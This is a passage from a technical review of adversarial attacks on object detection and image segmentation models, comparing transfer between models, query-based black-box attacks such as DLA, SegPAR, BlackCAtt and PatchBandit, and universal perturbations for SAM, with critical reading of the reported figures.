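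These losses are much larger than those in the 49-pair test, and the attacks' different goals may explain why. Chen and colleagues raise the model's whole detection loss, for every object at once. Their larger ε is not the main reason, since the Faster R-CNN perturbation still took Mask R-CNN from 19.8 to 6.2, a loss of 69%, when they lowered ε to 8, below EBAD's 10. A shared backbone isn't enough to explain the gap either, since no ResNet-50 pair in the 2024 test lost more than 19.1%. The goal is the remaining difference between the attacks, but the datasets and trained weights also differ, so the comparison supports the explanation about goals without proving it.

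The result also seems hard to reconcile with the 2023 joint experiment, in which PSPNet gave the false label to few pixels when the perturbations were made using only detectors. The two tests differ in at least five ways.

| | 2023, detectors to PSPNet | 2026, Faster R-CNN to Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One chosen false label | Any loss of accuracy |
| Victim's task | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation |
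| Backbones | ResNet-50 in PSPNet, not stated for the detectors | ResNet-50 in both |
| Training images | COCO for the detectors, Cityscapes for PSPNet | BDD100k for both |
| ε | 10 and 20 | 16 |

The tasks in the 2026 test overlap. Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that predicts a mask inside each detected box, so a perturbation that ruins the boxes also ruins the masks. PSPNet doesn't use boxes, so an attack on a detector can affect it only by changing the features it extracts from the image.

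The attack's goal probably matters even more, because accuracy loss can transfer when particular errors do not. Chen and colleagues counted the objects each model reported under the Faster R-CNN perturbation, and Faster R-CNN produced many more false objects than Mask R-CNN, especially riders and motorcycles. The perturbation reduced both models' accuracy but caused different errors, and Chen and colleagues' defence relies on this difference. Counting only matching false labels would have shown much weaker transfer.

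Testing an untargeted attack from a detector on a semantic segmentation model with the same backbone and training images would separate the causes, but nobody has yet done this. The closest evidence is still the 2017 test by Xie and colleagues, in which perturbations generated on a detector lowered the mIoU of a segmentation model with the same backbone by about 12 points.

An attacker with both models' weights doesn't need transfer. Chen and colleagues added the losses of a detector and an instance segmentation model and computed one perturbation against both. Judging by the scores, the models were RetinaNet with PVT and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50. The perturbation lowered the detector's score from 29.8 to 0.12 and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 0.37. Attacking the detector alone had lowered the segmentation model's score only to 7.1.

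### How much a shared backbone explains

The full matrix has 110 pairs of different models. Grouping them by backbone gives the following ranges.

| Surrogate and victim | Pairs | Share of clean mAP the victim kept |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets of the same depth | 24 | 1 to 29% |
| ResNets of different depth | 32 | 8 to 48% |
| ResNet surrogate, transformer backbone in the victim | 24 | 25 to 65% |
| Transformer backbone in the surrogate, ResNet victim | 24 | 34 to 83% |
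| Transformer backbones in both | 6 | 34 to 83% |

A matching ResNet is a strong predictor of transfer, since every victim in the first group lost more than two thirds of its mAP. But the ranges overlap a good deal, partly because some surrogates are better than others. Perturbations from RetinaNet with ResNet-50 left every other ResNet model, including those with 101 layers, at 3.2 mAP or less. Perturbations from Mask2Former, the worst surrogate, left the ResNet detectors with at least 80% of their clean scores.

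The rule fails for Swin-T. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN with Swin-T lowered Mask2Former, which has the same backbone, to 7.1, but those from RetinaNet with ResNet-50 lowered it almost as far, to 7.3. Mask2Former's perturbations lowered Faster R-CNN with Swin-T only from 31.8 to 22.4. The same backbone can evidently learn rather different features when trained in different models.

Detection transformers are another exception. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) attacked four versions of DETR, two with ResNet-50 and two with ResNet-101, and tested each version's perturbations on the others and on a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. They measured transfer as the mAP points the victim lost divided by those the surrogate lost, so the rate can exceed 100%.

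Perturbations made on DETR with ResNet-50, using projected gradient descent limited to changes of 10, transferred to DETR with ResNet-101 at a rate of 106%. The rate for Faster R-CNN was 55%, although it also uses ResNet-50. In this test, sharing the detector's design mattered more than sharing the backbone's depth.

The transfer that Nazeri and colleagues call "limited" still lowered Faster R-CNN's score on COCO by about 18 points, or 55% of the surrogate's 32.5-point loss. The transfer rate can also mislead when the two models have different clean scores. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, the rate rose to 78%, but Faster R-CNN started from 55.3 mAP and DETR from 37.8, so Faster R-CNN had more points to lose. It lost 47% of its clean score, while DETR lost 88%.

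Weak attacks also get higher transfer rates. On COCO, a single gradient step transferred from DETR to Faster R-CNN at a rate of 67%, compared with 55% for ten steps. But the single step lowered Faster R-CNN's score by only about 8.5 points, half as much as ten steps did.

DETR is easier to attack than it appeared in the 49-pair test. It lost just 8% there when the attacker had its weights, and Nguyen and colleagues describe it as relatively robust. With the same limit of 10, Nazeri and colleagues lowered its score from 42.0 to 9.5, a loss of 77%. The small loss in the 49-pair test came from EBAD's attack being badly suited to DETR.

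Clothing patterns that hide people from cameras also transfer unevenly. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) optimised large, plainly visible printed patterns that cover most of the body. A pattern made for YOLOv5 hid people from YOLOv2 in 87% of cases, but patterns made for YOLO models hid them from Faster R-CNN in only 4 to 30%. Plain white or grey clothing hid people from Faster R-CNN in 5 to 6% of cases, so the pattern that transferred worst did no better than plain clothing.

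Transfer also depended on direction. Patterns from Deformable DETR fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, but patterns from YOLO models fooled Deformable DETR 16 to 62% of the time. Another comparison in the same paper reports 79% success for a YOLOv2 pattern on Faster R-CNN, which contradicts the upper limit of 30%, so the figures for that detector need caution. Newer YOLO models seem harder to fool. With the YOLOv2 pattern, YOLOv8 still found 64% of people, and YOLOv12 found 92%.

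### FSPGD: pulling similar features apart

Segmentation researchers have tried to improve transfer without extra surrogates or queries. Park, Park and Shin (2025) attack a middle layer of a single surrogate in *FSPGD*. They noticed that a segmentation model gives two separate cars in a photograph very similar features, and that ordinary attacks leave this similarity in place. They think the perturbation therefore repeats on every car and varies too little to fool other models.

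Their attack combines two terms. Write f(x)ᵢ for the features of the clean image at position i, and cos for the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The terms are

E = − average over positions i of cos( f(x)ᵢ, f(x + δ)ᵢ )

I = − ½ · average over selected pairs (p, q) of cos( f(x + δ)ₚ, f(x + δ)_q )

Raising E moves each position away from its clean features. Raising I makes pairs of positions less alike, but only pairs whose similarity in the clean image exceeds 0.5. Two cars with a similarity of 0.9 would count, and a car and a patch of road with 0.2 would not. At step t of T, the attacker climbs

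(t / T) · E + (1 − t / T) · I

so the early steps mostly separate similar regions and the later ones mostly push features away from their original values. The schedule turned out to be essential. I was weak on its own, and a fixed half-and-half mix did no better than E alone.

Dispersion reduction, the 2019 attack on middle layers, does nearly the opposite by making all features more alike. Each method beat attacks on the surrogate's output in its own paper's tests, so disturbing the middle layers may matter more than the direction of the disturbance. Park and colleagues did not include dispersion reduction in their comparisons.

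The tests covered transfer between convolutional and transformer models in both directions, with ε = 8 and 20 steps. The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes. SegFormer is a small transformer model, and Mask2Former has a Swin backbone here too.

| Surrogate | Victim | Clean | Projected gradient descent | FSPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 64.6 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | SegFormer | 60.6 | 48.8 | 36.6 |
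| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | Mask2Former | 68.2 | 59.6 | 36.9 |
| SegFormer | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 64.6 | 29.9 | 10.1 |
| SegFormer | Mask2Former | 68.2 | 48.4 | 39.9 |
| Mask2Former | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 64.6 | 39.4 | 15.6 |
| Mask2Former | SegFormer | 60.6 | 49.3 | 36.9 |

FSPGD did more damage in every row, but the transformer victims kept more than half of their accuracy. An older attack that carries momentum from one gradient step to the next achieves part of FSPGD's lead over projected gradient descent with less computation. It lowered Mask2Former's score to 46.9 using the same PSPNet surrogate.

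Transfer between transformers and other models is not reliably easier in either direction. Perturbations made on transformers harmed PSPNet more than those made on PSPNet harmed transformers. In the 2026 matrix, however, perturbations made on Mask2Former, a transformer, transferred poorly, while Mask2Former was fairly vulnerable to perturbations made on other models.

### SegTrans: hiding the context

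*SegTrans* starts from a different weakness of earlier attacks. Segmentation models use context, so a person in the saddle helps a model recognise a motorcycle, and context can help the model recover from a perturbation. The attack therefore hides most of the context while it computes the gradient. At each step it makes five copies of the perturbed image and divides each into 16 cells. It keeps a random rectangle in every cell and blacks out the rest. The attacker then raises the sum of the surrogate's losses on the five copies:

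Σⱼ CE( f( (x + δ) ⊙ mⱼ ), y )

Here CE is the classification loss, y is the correct label map, and mⱼ is a mask that is 1 inside the rectangles and 0 elsewhere. Like the random resizing of 2021, the masks keep changing the surrogate's input, which makes it harder for the perturbation to overfit.

The paper reports an "attack success rate" that is really the number of mIoU points lost. Subtracting it from the clean score shows how much the backbone matters. DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 scores 75.6 on clean Pascal VOC images. At ε = 8, its score depended on the surrogate as follows:

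- **FCN with ResNet-101** (same backbone, different architecture): 2.1
- **DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-50** (same architecture, shallower backbone): 16.8
- **DeepLabV3+ with MobileNet** (same architecture, unrelated backbone): 50.7

In these figures, the surrogate's backbone matters, while its architecture makes fairly little difference. *SegTrans* concludes more broadly that the choice of surrogate has little impact. It used only convolutional models, so the attack's performance against transformers is unknown.

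On average, SegTrans lowered victim models' scores by 8.55 points more than EBAD did. The comparison lists one surrogate per test, with no explanation of how EBAD, an ensemble attack, was run with only one. SegTrans also used stronger perturbations. Its PSNR was 30.6 and EBAD's was 37.8, which correspond to typical changes of about 7.6 and 3.3 per colour value, under a shared limit of 8. Strength doesn't fully explain the gap, because a momentum attack with typical changes of about 6.3 lowered scores slightly less than EBAD did.

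Progress since 2021 is smaller than the SegTrans and FSPGD papers suggest. Both methods and the 2021 dynamic scaling attack have been tested on transfer from PSPNet with ResNet-50 to PSPNet with ResNet-101 on Pascal VOC, at an ε of about 8. Dynamic scaling cut the victim's mIoU from a clean score of 78–79 to 16.1, SegTrans to 17.1 and FSPGD to 22.2. The newer attacks are much faster, with 20 gradient computations for FSPGD and about 50 for SegTrans, compared with 1,000 for dynamic scaling, but they do no more damage on this pair of models.

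### Predicting transfer in advance

An attacker who knows that the victim uses a ResNet, and wants only to lower its accuracy, can expect a matching surrogate to work well. Predictions of how well an attack will transfer are much less reliable when the attacker wants to cause a specific error, or when the victim uses a transformer or comes from a different detector family. The attacker usually doesn't know the backbone. ResNet was a sensible guess in 2022, when most published detectors used it or a close relative, but RTMDet and the text-based detectors have since adopted other backbones.

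A company assessing how exposed its own model is has more information to use, because it can inspect the model's internals. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing against every possible surrogate is infeasible, and propose choosing a few based on their similarity to the company's model. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment, which compares two networks' responses to the same images and scores, from 0 to 1, how closely the networks agree on which images are alike.

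They recommend at least three surrogates, including at least one that resembles the company's model and one that doesn't. Most pairs of convolutional networks have similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.57, so they suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for "similar" and 0.35 for "dissimilar". The company would then attack each surrogate, try the perturbations on its own model and estimate the overall risk by regression.

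Cox and Bunzel report no experiments of their own and rely on earlier work that linked the similarity score to attack success. Nobody appears to have checked that link for detectors or segmentation models. The 2026 matrix would be a good place to start checking, because it already contains 110 measured transfers. If the score works, it should distinguish the two Swin-T backbones despite their shared name and rank RetinaNet above Mask2Former as a surrogate for Faster R-CNN.

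## 2024 to 2026: attacks that see only the final boxes or label map

An attacker who can't predict which surrogate's perturbations will transfer can query the victim model instead. The query attacks of 2021 and 2022 relied on confidence scores, but a system may not return any. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.90 and drops boxes that score below 0.50. A perturbation that lowers the score to 0.55 has nearly worked, but without scores the attacker sees the same label and the same box, perhaps shifted by a few pixels.

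When a classifier returns only a label, attackers can search for the shortest distance to its decision boundary, as in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026). A segmentation model has no single boundary of this kind. Its label map for a street scene of 512 by 1,024 pixels contains 524,288 labels, which give the attacker plenty of feedback, but it is hard to tell whether one wrong map is closer to success than another.

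### Judging progress from a label map

*Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why attacks designed for classifiers fail on segmentation models. First, those attacks start with an image that the model already gets wrong and reduce its distortion, but in segmentation, pixels return to their correct labels as the distortion shrinks. Second, successive changes interfere with each other, so a pixel mislabeled after one step may be labeled correctly after the next. Third, there are too many possible perturbations to search with few queries.

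They address the first problem by starting from the clean image and using a "proxy index" in place of a loss. The index is the mIoU of the returned label map, and they keep a change only if it lowers the mIoU. Pixel accuracy, the share of correctly labelled pixels, is a simpler index, but it worked less well in their tests, probably because it gives small classes little weight. Suppose an image has 99,000 road pixels and 1,000 pedestrian pixels, all labelled correctly, and a perturbation makes the model label every pedestrian pixel as road. Pixel accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%, but the mIoU falls from 100% to 49.5%, because the IoU is now 0% for pedestrians and 99% for road.

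Chen and colleagues define the attacker's goal using the correct label map, which an outsider wouldn't have. The model's own output for the clean image is an obvious substitute.

The index alone was not enough. When the researchers added faint random noise to the whole image at each step and kept the changes that strengthened the attack, PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 77.8 to 48.8 after 50 queries, but only to 47.2 after 200. They attributed the slowdown to interference between the steps and tried other shapes of noise. Separate square patches did more damage but were easy to see, so the researchers chose thin lines.

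### The Discrete Linear Attack

In the resulting method, the Discrete Linear Attack (DLA), every row or every column of the image receives either +ε or −ε. Intermediate values are not allowed, which shrinks the search a great deal. For horizontal lines in an image with 512 rows, the attacker has 512 signs to choose. The attack has two stages:

1. **Exploration.** For the first fifth of the queries, try random sets of lines, alternating between horizontal and vertical. Keep the set that gives the lowest mIoU.
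2. **Calibration.** Reverse all the signs in that set, then those in each half of the image, each quarter and so on. Keep each reversal that lowers the mIoU.

With a budget of 50 queries, exploration uses 10. The other 40 are enough to test the whole image, its halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, and nine blocks of the next size down.

Chen and colleagues tested DLA with ε = 8 on 150 Cityscapes images and 250 from ADE20K, a more varied dataset with 150 classes. They also tested seven existing attacks with the same mIoU feedback. The table lists mIoU scores and includes two of those attacks, Square Attack and Bandits (a gradient-estimating method).

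| Dataset | Victim | Clean | Square Attack, 200 queries | Bandits, 200 queries | DLA, 50 queries | DLA, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | PSPNet | 77.8 | 49.2 | 17.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabV3 | 77.7 | 56.2 | 26.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Cityscapes | MaskFormer | 73.9 | 49.8 | 26.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Cityscapes | SegFormer | 80.4 | 52.2 | 36.1 | 18.1 | 17.8 |
| ADE20K | PSPNet | 37.7 | 25.9 | 23.9 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
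| ADE20K | SegFormer | 43.7 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 28.9 | 27.9 |

DLA did more damage with 50 queries than either rival attack did with 200. On Cityscapes, it came close to the 2023 surrogate-guided attack by Cai and colleagues, which reduced PSPNet's score to between 0.9 and 1.6 after 20 queries with six surrogates. DLA needs no surrogates, but it doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong labels the model outputs.

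SegFormer was the most robust model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its transformer backbone, because MaskFormer, which combines a transformer decoder with a convolutional backbone, was no more robust than the convolutional models.

The extra queries made little difference. In a separate test, ten queries, enough for only two random sets of lines and eight sign reversals, already cut SegFormer's mIoU on Cityscapes to 18.9. Replacing the reversals with random updates weakened the 200-query attack by only 0.76 points on Cityscapes. The lines themselves therefore seem to cause most of the drop in mIoU, much as the untrained repeating pattern of Zhang, Benz and colleagues did in 2021. The main results leave out the natural control, a single random set of lines sent without feedback. If that worked nearly as well, DLA would be close to an image-agnostic perturbation that needs no queries.

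### RFPAR: a few pixels, changed completely

DLA changes every pixel slightly, whereas a sparse attack changes only a few pixels, each by any amount, so its budget is a number of pixels instead of ε. Song, Ko and Jung (2025), in *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks*, brought this approach to query-based attacks on detectors with RFPAR, which they presented at a conference in December 2024. The original RFPAR reads confidence scores, but it is included here because its successor, SegPAR, does not use them.

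RFPAR uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A small network takes the image and outputs positions and colours for a few pixels, with each colour channel set to either zero or its maximum. The reward is the total drop in the detector's confidence across the detected objects, plus one for each object that is no longer detected.

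The Remember and Forget Pixel Attack using Reinforcement Learning (RFPAR) alternates between two phases. The "remember" phase stores the altered image with the highest reward so far. Once that reward has stopped improving for a while, the "forget" phase resets the network, which then starts from the stored image and alters more pixels. The reset keeps the search from repeating the same kind of change. The number of pixels per round is the average of the image's height and width times a rate α, which gives 28 pixels for a 640 by 480 image with α = 0.05.

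Song and colleagues attacked the smallest version of YOLOv8 and DDQ, a detection transformer, on COCO.

| Victim | α | Objects removed | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Pixels changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 0.01 | 65% | 39.8 | 21.8 | 521 | 1,403 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.05 | 91% | 39.8 | 11.1 | 2,043 | 1,254 |
| DDQ | 0.01 | 60% | 37.6 | 12.5 | 391 | 1,450 |
| DDQ | 0.05 | 83% | 37.6 | 5.4 | 1,780 | 1,528 |

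The reported changed area is 0.02% of a COCO image, but 2,043 pixels would be about 0.7% of a 640-by-480 image.

The RFPAR paper also reports that the attack matched GARSDC's 29-point drop in mAP with 53% fewer queries, and exceeded the 21-point drop from the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA). The figures for the older attacks match those published for PRFA on YOLOv3 and GARSDC on YOLOX. The comparison therefore seems to involve three different detectors and different perturbation limits, so it can't show which attack is more efficient.

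On a driving video with larger frames, RFPAR removed 94% of objects in 1,906 queries on average but lowered mAP by only 5 points. Song and colleagues attribute the small drop to mAP being an average over classes, which changes little when many objects of one class are lost. The threshold may also contribute, because they count an object as removed once its confidence falls to 0.5 or below, while mAP normally includes boxes with lower scores.

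### SegPAR: searching class by class

Song, Go and colleagues (2026), in *SegPAR*, adapted RFPAR to segmentation models that return only a label map. The reward in their label-only version is the number of pixels whose label changes divided by the number of pixels the attack alters. They found two faults in this version.

The first problem is that the search treats the image as a whole, so it soon concentrates its queries on a few large or easily disturbed regions and neglects the other classes. SegPAR uses the model's label map for the clean image to divide the image by class. The network then processes each class region separately and chooses pixels only inside it. SegPAR combines the changes from all regions into one image and tests them with one query, but it calculates each region's reward only from that region's pixels.

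This uses each query better than PRFA's parallel squares, which shared one result, because a label map shows which regions changed. The regions aren't fully independent, because a change in one can also affect labels in neighboring ones.

The second fault is that the reward compares each label map with the one from the previous step. It therefore rewards pixels that return to their original label or switch from one wrong label to another. If a step newly mislabels 100 pixels, restores 80 and moves 20 between wrong labels, the old reward counts 200 changes, although the number of wrong pixels has risen by only 20. SegPAR's "discrepancy reward" compares both maps with the model's original output, so a newly wrong pixel counts +1, a restored one −1 and the rest 0, for a total of 20 in this example. This reward addresses the interference that Chen and colleagues described in 2024.

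Song and colleagues tested 100 images from each dataset, allowing up to 1,000 queries per image and aiming to change at most 5% of pixels. The table gives mIoU, followed in brackets by the share of pixels changed and the average number of queries. SETR is another transformer model.

| Dataset | Victim | Clean | RFPAR, labels only | SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | PSPNet | 79.3 | 15.3 (4.6%, 991) | 5.7 (3.5%, 919) |
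| Cityscapes | SegFormer | 80.2 | 56.6 (4.5%, 959) | 34.1 (4.0%, 960) |
| Cityscapes | SETR | 78.0 | 52.7 (4.5%, 963) | 48.1 (3.9%, 940) |
| ADE20K | PSPNet | 38.0 | 14.3 (4.4%, 999) | 8.7 (3.1%, 965) |
| Pascal VOC | PSPNet | 86.0 | 52.9 (4.0%, 984) | 24.0 (2.3%, 679) |

SegPAR did more damage with fewer pixels in every row, but it saved a substantial number of queries only on Pascal VOC. There, giving RFPAR the new reward lowered PSPNet's mIoU from 52.9 to 29.5, most of the way to SegPAR's 24.0. On Cityscapes, the new reward made RFPAR slightly less effective, raising mIoU from 15.3 to 17.1, and the attack improved only with the class-by-class search added. Song and colleagues suggest that useful changes are so rare in large images that the new, stricter reward is usually zero, which stalls the search.

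Adversarial training made the attacked models more robust, especially on Cityscapes. Under SegPAR, two adversarially trained versions of PSPNet scored 40.5 and 38.4, compared with 5.7 for the ordinary version.

DLA seems to need far fewer queries than SegPAR on Cityscapes, where 50 queries reduced PSPNet's score to 2.1 and SegFormer's to 18.1. On ADE20K, SegPAR reduced both models' scores further than DLA did, leaving SegFormer at 20.9, compared with 27.9 after 200 queries of DLA. The comparison is loose because the image samples differ, and the trained weights may too. DLA draws faint lines across the whole image, while SegPAR scatters dots of extreme colour. In a street scene of 512 by 1,024 pixels, 3.5% of the pixels is more than 18,000 dots.

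### BlackCAtt: finding the pixels a detection depends on

An attacker who receives only boxes and labels has no score for a single object that falls gradually during the attack, as mIoU does in segmentation. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gets around this by using most of its queries to find which pixels the detection depends on.

BlackCAtt uses an existing tool called ReX to cover parts of the image and record whether the object is still detected. ReX uses the results to rank the pixels and extract a minimal sufficient set. The detector still reports the object when everything outside this set is masked, and every pixel in the set is needed. BlackCAtt then adds noise only to pixels in the set, trying those inside the box, those outside it and all of them. One version chooses pixels by combining two rankings, and the other places soft spots of noise around the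 highest-ranked points. After an attack succeeds, both versions reduce the noise as far as they can.

The sufficient sets extended beyond the object's box for about 62% of detections by YOLOv11, 63% by the detection transformer RT-DETR and 75% by Faster R-CNN. For confident detections, most of the set still lies inside the box, with an average of 94% inside for YOLOv11's most confident ones. Disturbing only the pixels outside the box can make a detector miss an object, but this works less often than disturbing those inside.

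Using only boxes and labels, and under a limit on visible change, the two versions removed YOLOv11's detection on 28% and 31% of COCO images, changed the label on 17% and 19%, and added a false object on 50% and 48%. Noise around the edges of the box had these effects on 10%, 4% and 23% of images. Navaratnarajah and colleagues show the results for the other two detectors only as curves. RT-DETR was the most robust, and false objects were easiest to add on Faster R-CNN. In a preliminary test on Faster R-CNN, a single application of noise inside the box added a false object in 328 cases but removed the real one in only 8.

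They also used the sufficient sets to restrict score-based attacks. On YOLOv11, limiting Square Attack to the sufficient pixels cut the share of pixels it changed from 98.7% to 7.2% and lowered its success rate at removing a detection from 27.7% to 24.0%. Both versions had the same limit on the length of the total change, as defined earlier for universal perturbations, so the restricted version could alter each pixel about 3.7 times as strongly.

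The next table gives success rates for attacks that use scores. Sparse-RS is a random search that changes a few pixels, and the last row is the sparse version of BlackCAtt.

| Attack | Remove, YOLOv11 | Remove, RT-DETR | Add, YOLOv11 | Add, RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.7% | 8.1% | 79.2% | 93.9% |
| Square Attack, sufficient pixels only | 24.0% | 4.7% | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| Sparse-RS | 76.9% | 18.0% | 88.2% | 95.8% |
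| Sparse-RS, sufficient pixels only | 64.1% | 17.1% | 73.7% | 91.2% |
| BlackCAtt with scores, sparse | 58.2% | 17.4% | 65.3% | 90.2% |

It was much harder to hide objects from RT-DETR than from YOLOv11, but even easier to make RT-DETR detect extra ones. Restricting the attacks to sufficient pixels lowered success in every column, but made the changes smaller and less visible.

BlackCAtt's query averages leave out the calls used to find the sufficient pixels, about 2,125 per image. Square Attack needed 107 queries on average to add a false object on YOLOv11, and the version restricted to those pixels needed 23. With the search included, the restricted attack needs about 20 times as many calls as the ordinary one. Navaratnarajah and colleagues point out that an attacker can reuse the pixels for other goals on the same image. Even spread over all three goals, the search would take about 700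 calls for each.

The main tests also used only images in which the detector found exactly one object. In a small test on images with several objects, Square Attack removed YOLOv11's detections only 4.4% of the time, and the restricted version 4.2%. The researchers suggest that some attacks may fail because an image can contain several sufficient sets, and BlackCAtt attacks only one.

### Patches that grow when progress stalls

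A patch attack covers one square of the image with an arbitrary pattern, which someone could print and put in front of a camera. The attacker can trade the number of queries against the size of the patch. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, June 2026) presents PatchBandit, which makes this trade explicit. Like RFPAR, it reads confidence scores.

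In each round, PatchBandit picks a position for the patch, favouring positions whose features have been associated with success so far. It queries the model with several random variations of the patch on the image, then shifts the pattern towards the variations that lowered the confidence most. If several rounds bring no improvement, it enlarges the patch. An attack succeeds if the confidence of the image's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less.

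The table compares this with a patch fixed at 160 pixels wide. YOLOS is a transformer detector. Patch areas and query counts are medians.

| Victim | Patch | Success | Area of image | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Growing | 77.5% | 8.3% | 1,079 |
| YOLOv5 | Growing sooner | 77.7% | 8.3% | 529 |
| YOLOv5 | Fixed | 71.1% | 14.8% | 133 |
| Faster R-CNN | Growing | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 |
| Faster R-CNN | Fixed | 79.6% | 14.8% | 111 |
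| YOLOS | Growing | 59.1% | 8.3% | 290 |
| YOLOS | Growing sooner | 60.8% | 14.8% | 48 |
| YOLOS | Fixed | 55.4% | 14.8% | 35 |

A patch with little more than half the area took eight times as many queries on YOLOv5, while a patch one sixteenth the size took only 60% more on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv5, enlarging the patch sooner halved the queries without making the final patch larger or the attack less successful. The choice of position mattered less than one would expect from the design, since a version that ignored the features of each position did slightly better on YOLOv5 (78.9%).

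MohajerAnsari and colleagues give the median query count for YOLOv5 as both 1,079 and 49. A second table also gives smaller counts of 8 for Faster R-CNN and 6 and 5 for the fixed patches. Each larger figure is exactly 22 times the smaller one plus one, so the smaller figures probably count rounds of 22 queries. The YOLOS counts don't fit this formula but may also be rounds, in which case the true query counts would be far higher. The claim that PatchBandit needs over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier patch attack, which took about 110,000, is based on the figure of 49. With 1,079 queries, the factor is about 100.

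The reported fall in confidence on Faster R-CNN, 0.075, is also puzzling because an attack needed a fall of 0.25 to count as a success.

### Agent-OBJ: one budget for two detectors

The joint experiment of 2023 left open how to count queries against two models and how often both failed on the same image. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) answer both questions for a different kind of attack. They insert a computer-generated pedestrian into recorded driving scenes, rather than perturbing an image, and try to make two detectors miss it. YOLOv10x uses the camera image, and MambaFusion combines cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances.

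A language model edits the text prompts that control the pedestrian's shape and appearance, and other models turn the prompts into a 3D figure. The attack renders the figure into the camera image and simulates its LiDAR reflections. It reads the boxes and confidence scores from both detectors and keeps an edit only if it improves a combined score, which also rewards figures that resemble real pedestrians and work equally well from all sides.

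The attack tests each figure on both detectors in four orientations, which takes eight queries. It makes a new figure for each video frame, and the budget of 800 queries per frame allows 100 attempts, or 400 calls to each detector. The table shows how often both detectors missed the figure.

| Method of choosing edits | 200 queries | 400 queries | 800 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 2.8% | 6.7% | 13.9% |
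| Best single edit each time | 31.5% | 37.0% | 61.2% |
| Language model | 37.0% | 45.9% | 64.0% |

Feedback from the detectors was essential, but the language model's lead over the simpler rule shrank to 2.8 points by 800 queries. The test used only 50 frames, five from each of ten scenes, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

The camera detector missed the figure in 68% of trials and the fusion detector in 96%. Both missed it in 64%, the lowest overlap possible given those two rates, so there is no sign that the attack makes the detectors fail together beyond making each fail often. The attack needed feedback from both detectors to reach this joint rate. Figures optimised against the camera detector alone fooled both only 20.3% of the time, and those optimised against the fusion detector alone 13.7%.

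The finished figures also transferred to other models without further queries. The joint rate was 53.7% when DINO, another camera detector, replaced YOLOv10x, and 66.2% when BEVFusion replaced MambaFusion. All of these tests were in simulation, with no physical figures.

### Feedback, budgets and results

The table lists a representative result for each attack. The query counts are averages for RFPAR and SegPAR, a median for PatchBandit, and fixed budgets for DLA and Agent-OBJ.

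| Attack | What the attacker reads | Queries per image or frame | Victim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | Label map | 50 | PSPNet, Cityscapes | mIoU from 77.8 to 2.1 |
| RFPAR | Boxes, labels and scores | 1,254 | YOLOv8 | mAP from 39.8 to 11.1 |
| RFPAR, labels only | Label map | 991 | PSPNet, Cityscapes | mIoU from 79.3 to 15.3 |
| SegPAR | Label map | 919 | PSPNet, Cityscapes | mIoU from 79.3 to 5.7 |
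| BlackCAtt | Boxes and labels | About 2,125, plus the attack itself | YOLOv11 | Detection removed on 28 to 31% of images |
| BlackCAtt with scores, sparse | Boxes, labels and scores | About 2,125, plus 133 | YOLOv11 | Detection removed on 58.2% of images |
| PatchBandit | Boxes, labels and scores | 1,079 | YOLOv5 | Top class suppressed on 77.5% of images |
| Agent-OBJ | Boxes and scores from two detectors | 800 in total | YOLOv10x and MambaFusion | Both miss the figure in 64.0% of trials |

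Hiding the scores has done little to hinder attacks on segmentation models, at least when any wrong labels will do, because attackers can still measure gradual progress from the label map. Detectors that return only boxes and labels are better protected. The one attack in the table that works on them uses over 2,000 queries before it adds any noise, and then removes the object in fewer than a third of single-object images.

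## 2024 to 2026: universal perturbations for newer segmentation models

Query attacks such as DLA and SegPAR build a new perturbation for every image, whereas Metzen and colleagues used a single fixed pattern against an ordinary segmentation model in 2017. A fixed pattern is harder to find for the Segment Anything models, because the user picks the prompt after the attacker has finished the pattern. From SAM 2 onwards, the models also follow objects through video, so a pattern that hides an object in one frame must keep hiding it in later frames.

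The original SAM also returns masks without class labels, so the attacker has no correct-class score to lower. The model gives every pixel a score, and the pixels with positive scores form the mask.

### DarkSAM: one pattern for unknown prompts

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SAM Meets UAP* that the conventional attack on SAM works for individual images but fails to produce a single pattern for all images. They instead used contrastive learning, which compares the pattern's features with those of altered copies of the pattern and of ordinary images.

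*DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) handles the unknown prompt by training on many prompts. For each training image, the attack gives SAM ten random points or boxes and merges the masks it returns. The merged mask covers most of what a user might ask for. The attack then pushes the values inside the mask towards −1 and those outside it towards +1, to swap object and background. A second, smaller loss term splits the image into coarse shapes and fine texture and steers the perturbation towards the texture, because earlier work had suggested that SAM relies on texture more than shape.

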